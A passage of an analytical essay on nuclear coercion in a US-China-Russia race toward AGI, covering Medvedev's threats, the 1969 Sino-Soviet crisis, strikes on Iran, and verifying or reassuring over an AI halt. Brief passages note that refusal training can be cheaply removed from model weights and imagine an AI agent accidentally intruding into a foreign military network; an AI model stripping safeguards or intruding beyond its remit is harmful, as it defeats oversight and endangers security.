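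Medvedev's role makes the threats easier to dismiss. The same report quotes Russia's ambassador in London as saying that Medvedev speaks as a private person, not for the government. The Kremlin can therefore use his threats to frighten Western voters without committing itself. But because it can also disown them, Western governments can infer little from them about what Putin will do.

Some threats can't be judged by their results. In February 2026 Medvedev said that if Britain and France gave Ukraine nuclear weapons technology, Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons against all three countries. Russian intelligence had accused Britain and France of planning to do so, and Ukraine's foreign ministry called the accusation absurd, according to Eurocom's *Медведев заплаши Франция и Великобритания с ядрен удар* (2026). If Britain and France never had such a plan, the threat can't have prevented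 a transfer.

Medvedev went further in an article published on 23 November 2026, saying that Russia's opponents had already created situations in which Moscow considered a nuclear strike, according to Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026). He wrote of a "preventive" strike, though the main case he described was a nuclear response to large conventional attacks. He also said that Russia had not yet had a direct need to use nuclear weapons, and that the decision was Putin's. Four days earlier, Putin had joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that a nuclear war can't be won and must never be fought, according to Vesti.bg's *Медведев заплаши с „превантивен ядрен удар* (2026).

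The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank cited by the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA in *Сигнал" для Запада* (2026), thinks the November threats are part of an information campaign, not preparation for escalation. It thinks the Kremlin wants Western governments to stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes deep inside Russia. It adds that Ukraine has made such strikes for several years without making Russian nuclear use any more likely.

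The evidence supports ISW's claim about the pattern, since Ukraine crossed one supposed red line after another and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its claim about likelihood is harder to establish. If each major escalation had carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear use, there would still have been about an 82 per cent chance of ten escalations passing without it. Ten escalations without nuclear use are therefore weak evidence that the risk was zero.

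Downes and Glaser take a more cautious view than ISW. In 2024 they wrote that if Russia began to lose badly, Putin might make a nuclear threat to end the war on his terms. They judged that such a threat could win at least limited concessions, because he cares so much about the outcome. But the threat would probably require visible preparations to launch a weapon, and Russia would have to consider a massive conventional response from NATO. So far, Russia has made its threats mostly through speeches, articles and changes in doctrine.

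### What carries over to a dispute over AGI

If a lagging state ordered the United States to stop developing AGI, it would face much the same difficulty that Russia has had in trying to stop arms deliveries. American laboratories advance through many small steps, and no single training run is an obvious reason to start a nuclear war, just as no single shipment of missiles was. The United States could wait after each step, see that no attack had followed, and then take the next.

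The stakes might be much higher for the lagging state than they were for most past challengers. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons could provide leverage if the stakes were exceptionally high or if conventional forces couldn't achieve the challenger's goal. Both conditions could hold in a dispute over AGI. A state that expected to lose its deterrent might think its survival was at risk, and neither Russia nor China could send troops to occupy an American data centre.

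One reason given for the failure of past nuclear threats is that an attack may ruin the territory in dispute. This applies less to an AI race, because destroying a data centre would give a lagging state some of what it wants. But attacking the United States would be far more dangerous, because it could destroy the attacker, whereas most past targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American leaders might also be just as determined as the lagging state's, if they were equally afraid of coming second.

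The lagging state would have to convince its rival that it believed its own survival was at stake, even though the danger was still a forecast. A first nuclear threat over AGI might help, because it would surprise people who think of AI as a commercial technology. In Downes and Glaser's theory, a surprise threat from a state without a nuclear advantage works by showing its rival that the state cares more than the rival had thought. A tenth threat would reveal much less, as Medvedev's repeated warnings suggest.

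Past success rates would give a leader little guidance on whether to make a nuclear threat. In the earlier worked example, a threat with a 20 per cent chance of success was worthwhile only if the rival was more than 25 per cent likely to gain and exploit a disarming capability. With Downes and Glaser's 30 per cent success rate, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent. But their ten cases are compatible with a success rate as low as 7 per cent, which would raise the threshold to about 52 per cent, or as high as 65 per cent, which would lower it to about 9 per cent.

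## What happened when nuclear powers tried to stop another state's weapons programme?

In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might use nuclear weapons to destroy China's young nuclear programme. This crisis is the closest precedent for a nuclear threat over AGI, because one nuclear power was threatening another's most important new technology. The threats helped bring China into talks about a disputed border, but China kept its nuclear weapons. The United States had considered attacking the same programme a few years earlier and decided against it. In 2025 and 2026 the United States attacked Iran's programme with conventional weapons.

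### How the 1969 crisis began

China and the Soviet Union became allies in 1950. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb, but it broke the promise two years later, while negotiating a test ban with the United States. China continued alone and tested its first bomb in October 1964. By then the two governments were quarrelling over who should lead the communist world and over parts of their border.

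Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, reconstructs the 1969 border crisis from Chinese, Russian and American sources. On the night of 1 March, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid in foxholes on Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), a small island in the Ussuri River. The next morning, 20 to 30 Chinese border guards marched across the ice towards the island. Soviet guards came out to order them off, as they had many times before. The Chinese stood in two rows, and the front row seemed to be unarmed. Then the front row scattered and the men behind opened fire. Gerson puts the number of Soviet dead at 31, while Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of declassified American documents, puts it at about 50.

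Mao Zedong apparently meant the ambush to deter Moscow by showing that China would fight back. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and Moscow had then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Soviet leaders instead saw the ambush as the act of a government reckless enough to attack a far stronger nuclear power. On 15 March the two armies fought over the island again. This time the Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. Moscow then kept its missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days.

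### Why China came to believe the threats

Moscow wanted talks on the border, so it combined offers to negotiate with hints of nuclear attack. A Soviet radio station told Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had a practically unlimited range and could carry nuclear warheads, and that China had nothing to match them. Soviet leaders never made a nuclear threat in person, and when Western newspapers reported the broadcast as one, Moscow denied making any.

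China took little notice at first. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Moscow formally proposed talks on 29 March and again on 11 April, and Beijing answered the second note by telling Moscow to calm down. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Mao that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength". In May China said it would negotiate if Moscow first accepted that the old border treaties were unequal, a condition Moscow had found unacceptable in 1964 and still did.

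Over the summer the Soviets did more to back up their words. Bomber units moved to Mongolia and Siberia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the region where China tested its bombs.

Soviet officials also began asking foreigners, including communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy, how they would react to an attack on those sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch in Washington what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. According to Stearman's record, which Burr published, he replied that he couldn't predict this exactly, but that the United States would be seriously concerned and would want to stay out of any major conflict.

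American officials disagreed about what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that the Soviets were probably just curious, and that the chance of a Soviet attack was substantially less than even. Henry Kissinger thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. He also suspected that Moscow wanted China to believe that Washington knew about the plan and didn't mind.

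On 27 August Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments about an attack. Gerson argues that this news did more than anything else to convince Beijing that the threats were real, because a state would be unlikely to discuss an attack with foreign governments unless it was seriously considering one.

The dates fit this explanation less well than Gerson suggests. China created a national air-defence group on 27 August, the day Helms spoke, but Beijing was 12 hours ahead of Washington and American newspapers did not carry the story until the 28th. A Chinese statement in June had already mentioned a press report of Soviet soundings about nuclear war. The deaths in Xinjiang, which Gerson treats as a turning point for Mao, may have mattered more than Helms's remarks.

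### China's alarm after it agreed to talk

On 10 September Mao agreed to a meeting, and the next day Kosygin flew to Beijing and met Zhou at the airport. Chinese leaders feared that his aircraft might carry commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia, so they put troops in the area on alert. Zhou told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end". He was threatening a long ground war, because China's nuclear forces were too weak to rely on. The CIA estimated that they consisted of fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers.

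The meeting reassured Chinese leaders for only a few days. When they reviewed the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior official had met him at the airport when he returned to the Soviet Union, and concluded that he might not speak for his government. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that if Moscow attacked China's nuclear test site, the world would find out only afterwards.

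The two governments then agreed to begin talks in Beijing on 20 October, but Chinese leaders grew more afraid. Lin Biao, the defence minister, expected a surprise attack on 1 October, China's national day. He proposed emptying a reservoir near Beijing so that the Soviets couldn't blow up its dam, but Zhou stopped him because the water would have flooded dozens of communities. When no attack came, Chinese leaders concluded that one was still coming. They feared that the aircraft bringing the Soviet delegation might carry nuclear weapons.

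Mao left Beijing for Wuhan, and Lin went to Suzhou. On 18 October, without Mao's prior approval, Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and the nuclear missile units to prepare for launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin's order included a type of missile that was not yet operational, which suggests he didn't know exactly what weapons he had. He refused to sleep until the Soviet plane had landed without incident. The talks began on 20 October.

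China put its nuclear forces on alert after Moscow's threats had already worked. Beijing had agreed to negotiate and had proposed the date itself, but its leaders thought the talks might be cover for an attack. The Soviet Union had convinced them that it might attack, but not that complying would prevent it. Gerson thinks China's reaction almost certainly went further than Moscow intended.

### What the threats won and what they cost

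Gerson calls the crisis a rare success for nuclear compellence. CIA analysts at the time thought Beijing had "flinched" because it dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the treaties were unequal. But Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations as early as 22 March, so the threats may only have hastened talks that China would eventually have accepted. The talks also achieved little, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the two sides didn't reach a conclusive settlement for more than a decade. Their 1991 agreement on that part of the border gave Zhenbao to China.

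The threats did not end China's nuclear programme. China tested nuclear devices on 23 and 29 September, in the middle of the crisis, and its arsenal is many times larger today. Moscow was asking for talks and had not made disarmament a condition for peace, so nobody can say how China would have responded to a demand to disarm. That demand would surely have been much harder to accept, because giving up its weapons would have made China more vulnerable to the country threatening it, while it could attend talks without conceding anything.

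Moscow may never have intended to attack. Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though a Soviet diplomat who later defected recalled that the defence minister had argued for one. The CIA thought Soviet leaders would have found a conventional air raid more tempting. But they could not be sure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons, and they feared being drawn into an endless war with China's enormous army. Soviet and Chinese archives are still largely closed, so these judgements could change. *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis* (Logan and Torigian, 2024) describes a new study that uses hundreds of sources earlier historians lacked or overlooked.

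The threats also gave China a strong reason to improve its relations with the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival. Nixon already wanted this, and in early August he asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to Beijing. The documents Burr collected suggest that Soviet pressure made China more receptive. The State Department noticed that when China hinted at interest, it often also expressed urgent worries about a Soviet attack. In October Kissinger told Beijing, again through Pakistan, that American destroyers would stop patrolling the Taiwan Strait. China responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in 1971, and Nixon followed in 1972.

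The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, an introduction to translated Chinese documents, says that this opening between China and the United States greatly strengthened Washington against Moscow and was one of the roots of the Soviet collapse. The claim about the collapse is hard to test, since the Soviet Union lasted another two decades and had many other problems. But Moscow lost more from even a modest improvement in relations between China and the United States than it gained from inconclusive border talks.

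### How far the 1969 crisis resembles a dispute over AGI

In 1969, the Soviet Union had roughly as many missiles and bombers as the United States, while China had fewer than ten missiles. Most Soviet military specialists didn't expect China to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. If Moscow still hesitated to attack, American officials would have good reason to doubt that a lagging Russia or China would attack the United States over AGI, because the United States has thousands of warheads.

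China also already had the bomb. Soviet air strikes could have destroyed its factories and perhaps all its weapons, but Chinese scientists would still have known how to build more. State Department analysts gave this as one reason to doubt that Moscow would attack. A state losing the AI race might attack while it could still prevent its rival from building the first AGI. Such an attack would be more worthwhile than a strike on China in 1969, but only if the attacker could find and destroy what its rival needed most.

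### Why the United States did not attack China in 1963 or 1964

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s, according to one of his advisers. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show how far his administration went in looking for ways to prevent China's first test. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled Kennedy musing that an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. Foster once spoke of an "accidental drop" on the sites, which Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) interprets as a bombing disguised as a mistake.

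Kennedy wanted Soviet help to stop China's nuclear weapons programme. He raised the subject with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and American officials approached Moscow again in 1963, during the negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev refused to cooperate. The Americans then began contingency plans for air attacks, and after talks in 1963 with Chiang Ching-kuo, a Taiwanese general, the CIA and the Pentagon considered a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

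McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Neither president ordered an attack, but Burr and Richelson found that there had been more than talk, and that Bundy himself had passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and tried to enlist Soviet diplomats' help.

One reason was a study by Robert Johnson, a State Department official, that questioned the assumption behind the planning. In late 1963 he concluded that Chinese nuclear weapons would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He expected the United States to remain able to do China far more harm than China could do to it, even if China built intercontinental missiles. He also thought that an attack without Soviet support would do heavy political damage. *How a State Department Study Prevented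 Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) gives the study too much credit in its title. Bundy was still drawn to using force after Johnson had finished, and by late summer 1964 the president was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. Moscow was also still refusing to join in.

American intelligence about the programme was also poor. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. When China tested it on 16 October 1964, the analysts were startled to find that it used highly enriched uranium, which is made in a different kind of plant. If the United States had bombed only the plutonium reactor, China might still have tested its bomb on time.

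After the test, officials in Washington still discussed an attack, but senior officials considered it only if China first committed major aggression against a neighbour. President Johnson had in effect decided to accept the Chinese bomb. When Davydov asked Stearman about a Soviet strike five years later, the superpowers' roles had reversed, and Washington wanted to stay out.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

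Iran's government has always denied wanting nuclear weapons, but by 2025 it had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need. President Trump demanded that it stop and threatened force, but Iran refused. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 bombs of about 13 tonnes each on the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. A submarine fired cruise missiles at a third nuclear site, near Isfahan.

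The attacks badly damaged all three places. Trump said they had obliterated the programme, but the Pentagon later estimated that they had set it back by up to two years. The uranium was a bigger problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the war. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten bombs, by the agency's usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb. Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors in July, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

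A second round of threats and negotiations also failed to make Iran give up enrichment. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad that April, after a ceasefire. Iran had by then lost many of its nuclear facilities, but the talks ended without an Iranian promise to abandon enrichment.

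The United States bombed Iran without fear of nuclear retaliation and with control of the air over much of the country. Even so, it needed a second war within nine months, and its threats before each war failed to get Iran to stop. A lagging state would have neither of these advantages against the United States.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

Force has sometimes worked better than it did in Iran. Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But the Syrian programme depended heavily on one building and on help from North Korea. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme. An attack therefore seems to work best when the target can't replace its programme on its own.

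AI development resembles the Syrian programme in some ways and the Iranian one in others. The largest data centres are easy to find and slow to replace, so they may be more exposed than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. But a trained AI model is a computer file, so its owner can copy it to another site far more easily than Iran could move 440 kilograms of uranium. The researchers would also keep their knowledge after an attack. An attacker might bomb the biggest data centre while the important advance was coming from better methods at a smaller one, which would be the same kind of mistake American analysts made in 1964.

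A state making a threat doesn't need to find every part of its rival's programme, because the rival has to dismantle it. But the rival may agree to much less. After the Soviet threats, China sent diplomats to a meeting, which it could leave at any time, and went on testing bombs. A lagging state might similarly frighten Washington into talks about AGI while the laboratories carried on working. Such talks would not remove the danger that had led the lagging state to make the threat, but they could still be worth having, especially if it mainly wanted limits on particular military uses of AI.

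The American decision to tolerate the Chinese bomb depended on Robert Johnson's judgement that the United States would remain much stronger. Officials in Moscow or Beijing could likewise decide to tolerate American AGI if they expected their nuclear forces to survive it. If they expected to lose the ability to retaliate, they would have a much stronger motive to act than the United States had in 1964, but they would be much less likely to succeed.

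## Why would giving up AGI make the threatened state safe?

In October 1969, China put its nuclear forces on alert because its leaders still expected a Soviet attack, even though they had already agreed to the talks Moscow wanted. American leaders who received a nuclear threat over AGI would also have to ask whether giving way would make their country safer, a question known as the assurance problem. If they expected an attack or a new demand either way, they would have no reason to stop developing AGI.

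Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with an implied assurance, "And if you stop I won't." Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, applied the same point to American foreign policy in *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges*. He argued that other states will comply with American demands only if they expect punishment "if and only if they defy us".

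Schelling thought this assurance was easier to give in deterrence than in compellence. A state that wants to deter its rival is already leaving it alone, so the rival can see what will happen if it complies. But a state that orders its rival to move back a mile has to show that it won't then demand a second mile, which Schelling thought was hard to do in advance without a long record of keeping its word.

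### Why strong states find it hard to reassure

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that military power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so. A strong state can easily punish a rival that refuses its demand, but it can just as easily make another demand after the rival complies. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains.

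A survey experiment in March 2018 tested this on 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to pressure American forces nearby. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more after the deal.

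Respondents rated China's threat and its assurance on five-point scales. Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and the assurance about 0.2 points less believable. A kept bargain made the assurance about a third of a point more believable without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

Military superiority also made respondents more willing to give way, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. But respondents were initially unsure whether China would carry out its threat. Cebul and colleagues point out that if a threat is already believable, extra power may do little except weaken the assurance. China's record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how far respondents trusted its assurance, and its military strength explained less than 1 per cent.

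When a state makes its threat more believable, it can make its promise not to punish less believable. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this the assurance dilemma. He studied the nuclear negotiations with Iran in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). *The Art of Coercion* (2025) adds South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and reports that strong states get their way only a third of the time.

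Brinkmanship makes the dilemma worse. A leader who gives local commanders the authority to launch makes it easier to believe that war could break out, but less certain that he could prevent it once his rival complied.

In 2002 and 2003 the United States demanded that Iraq give up its forbidden weapons, but would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if it did. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's senior ministers, had complained to United Nations inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq had no guarantee against attack however much it complied. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks that decade, some without witnesses or proper records, and it could not prove that they were gone. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Weak assurance may not fully explain Saddam's behaviour, since there is some evidence that he expected any American attack to be limited.

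Before Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In March 2011 the United States and its allies bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States arguably broke its word. Western governments said they were protecting civilians, and nobody in 2003 had foreseen the uprising. Libya's programme was also so rudimentary that it might never have produced a bomb. Even so, a government deciding whether to give up something that protects it can see that the American assurance lasted a little over seven years.

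### What American leaders would have to believe

American leaders would halt AGI development only if they believed that the nuclear threats would end, that the lagging state would not overtake the United States during the halt, and that they could prove they had stopped. Even slight doubts about all three might be enough for them to refuse.

Suppose the leading state's leaders value war at a loss of 100 and see a 10 per cent risk of it if they refuse to halt, an expected loss of 10. If they halt, they lose 3 in benefits from AI, but halting could also carry up to three risks. They might see a 4 per cent chance that the lagging state would start a war over a later demand, a 4 per cent chance that it would attack because it wrongly suspected them of cheating, and a 10 per cent chance that it would overtake them, which they value at a loss of 40. Each risk adds 4 to the expected loss from halting.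 Any one of them raises that loss to 7, so halting is still the better choice, but any two raise it to 11, so the leaders refuse.

Giving up AGI might not end the threats, because the lagging state would still have its nuclear weapons and would have learned that threatening to use them works. It could make the next threat over Taiwan or Ukraine. Cebul and colleagues suggest that assurances matter most when later disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because giving way now reveals how the target will behave next time. A halt to AGI invites similar demands, since the lagging state could then ask the United States to delete its existing models, and later to hand over its chips.

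A weaker state's promises should be easier to believe if Cebul and colleagues are right that power makes a state's promises less credible. But a halt would leave the lagging state stronger in later disputes than it would otherwise have been, which again creates a commitment problem.

Russia also has a poor record of keeping its promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. A lagging state could ask for less trust by acting in stages, for example by taking some of its missiles off alert each time the United States closed a data centre. Each government would then risk only a little before seeing what the other did.

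A halt would have to cover both countries to keep China from overtaking the United States. The United States could protect itself further by keeping its data centres idle but intact, so that it could restart them if China cheated. Washington would find such a halt easier to accept, but it would reassure Beijing less, because the American programme could resume within days. Dismantling the data centres would reassure Beijing but leave the United States unable to restart quickly if China cheated.

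Russia has no frontier programme to halt, so it would need China's agreement first. The Chinese government might not want to give up its own programme to make a Russian threat work.

### Proving that the work has stopped

A lagging state would have to check the AI systems it knew about and rule out secret ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think both would be very difficult. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

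Monitoring computing power would make it hard for a government to hide a very large new training run, at least if the run needed new buildings. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Sales records show roughly how many of these chips exist and who bought them. Satellites can photograph big data centres, along with their power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors with electricity meters could tell whether the chips inside were idle.

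But a meter can't show what a working chip is doing. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, so unless a halt shut down the whole AI industry, inspectors would need a way to tell the two uses apart. Engineers have proposed building such checks into the hardware. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible version could take several years to develop.

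Researchers could also keep improving their methods on a small number of chips. Suppose an agreement bans training runs on more than 100,000 chips, and each year better methods halve the number needed for the same result. After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough, and a monitor still looking for runs on more than 100,000 would miss a run of that size. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

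Inspectors could also watch a laboratory delete one copy of a trained model without knowing whether another existed. Monitoring would still limit what the laboratory could do with a hidden copy, because running thousands of copies at once also takes many chips. It would do less to stop the laboratory from altering the model. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

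Closer inspection would reveal more, but it could also help the lagging state catch up. An inspector who saw enough of an American lab's code to confirm that the lab had stopped developing AGI might also learn how its best model worked. American leaders would have to choose between proving that they had complied and protecting their lead.

A cap on the largest training runs would be much easier to verify than a ban on AGI, which would depend on unreliable tests of capability. A cap wouldn't remove the danger to the lagging state's deterrent, but it could give that state several more years to hide its missiles better or build more of them.

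### How the leading state could reassure its rival

The leading state might prevent a nuclear threat by convincing its rival that it would never use AGI to destroy it. Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call this strategy restraint. They argue that it could benefit the United States even if the rival's fear is mistaken, but give two reasons why an American promise would be hard to believe.

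The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a state from breaking a promise today may be too small to deter it after AGI. If the United States agreed to forfeit a trillion dollars for attacking Russia, for example, that would be a severe penalty now but might be trivial for an economy that AGI had made many times larger.

The other is the type shift problem, which arises because a country's intentions can change. New people take office, and those already there may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. Gaddafi received his assurances under George W. Bush, and the bombing began under Barack Obama.

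A state can make a promise more believable with a costly signal, an action whose downsides for the state reveal something about its intentions or change its later incentives. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Why it may fail to reassure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect rivals' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary |
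| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Moving troops | An aggressive state would also pay, then attack |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would also pay, then attack |
| Reducible cost | Now, with money back if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow | The deposit has to be worth more than dominance |

The troops and the foreign base come from older research on how states show that they are willing to fight. Patell and Guest find them badly suited to showing restraint. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to prevent an attack while it is still building AGI, so it would willingly make sacrifices to look harmless. They think escrow is more promising because the state would lose something concrete if it broke its promise. However, no government has tried anything like it on this scale.

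Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leading state to destroy its rival. For example, the United States might build AI systems that always refused to design weapons for a disarming strike, even at the US government's request. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A system that did refuse could still help with general research on sensors or materials, which the military could then use in a strike, and it might help build a successor that didn't refuse. Making the refusal permanent would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system that turns out to have the wrong goals.

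A more modest step would be for a developer to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The developer could easily delete the passage later, so this would only signal its intent. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be.

Their best argument is that the lagging state doesn't need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AGI can overcome nuclear deterrence, that the United States will gain that capability, or that it would attack if it did. In the earlier worked example, a nuclear threat was worthwhile only if the lagging state saw more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival would gain and exploit a disarming capability. Suppose its leaders see a 60 per cent chance that the United States gains the capability and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance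 that it exploits it. The combined chance is 30 per cent, so they make the threat. If American restraint lowered the chance of exploitation to 40 per cent, the combined chance would be 24 per cent and they would not make the threat. But if they were certain that the United States would gain the capability, the chance of exploitation would have to fall to 25 per cent or less, which would be hard for a promise to achieve.

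Frelinger and Mueller recommend a rideout strategy, which depends much less on trust. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and relies on a resilient AI industry and on counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A rival that expects an attack on American data centres to achieve little has less reason to attack, even if it doesn't trust American promises.

Rideout would do less than restraint to prevent a nuclear threat. Spare data centres don't protect American cities or make Russian or Chinese missiles safer from a disarming strike. Some preparations could add to the lagging state's fears, since a defence against AI-guided missiles might also work against its nuclear ones. Restraint addresses those fears directly, but the lagging state may not trust it. The United States could pursue both, and would probably need to, because rideout protects it if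 no one believes its promises.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US restrictions on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". China evidently doubted that accepting limits would make it safer, and American leaders under a nuclear threat would have similar doubts.

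Unofficial talks have sometimes achieved more than official ones. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the retired American general Jack Shanahan credits years of quiet meetings between experts for the late 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments would still have to agree on which incidents to report. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested reporting cases where an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country or an accidental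 cyberattack shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

If an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike. A prompt warning from Washington through the channel could help correct that error. But Chinese officials would have to believe the warning, and a government planning a strike would have every reason to send the same message.

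US and Chinese defence officials also held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help verify any future limit, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

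Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, in an interview cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The agreement would also still allow a human commander to use AI to find Chinese missiles. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

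Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). By contrast, Dario Amodei, whose phrase "eternal 1991" had given rivals a reason to distrust American intentions, called in September for the industry to pace its development of the most powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Foreign governments may give such statements some weight. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. But Amodei and Altman can't bind the American government, and their companies are still competing.

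A nuclear threat could make it harder for the United States to slow down. If American companies had asked for a pause, a president could defend it as a safety measure. After a public ultimatum from Moscow or Beijing, the same pause would look like surrender, and the president's opponents would ask what he planned to give up next.

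## Could nuclear doctrine name a rival's AI as a trigger?

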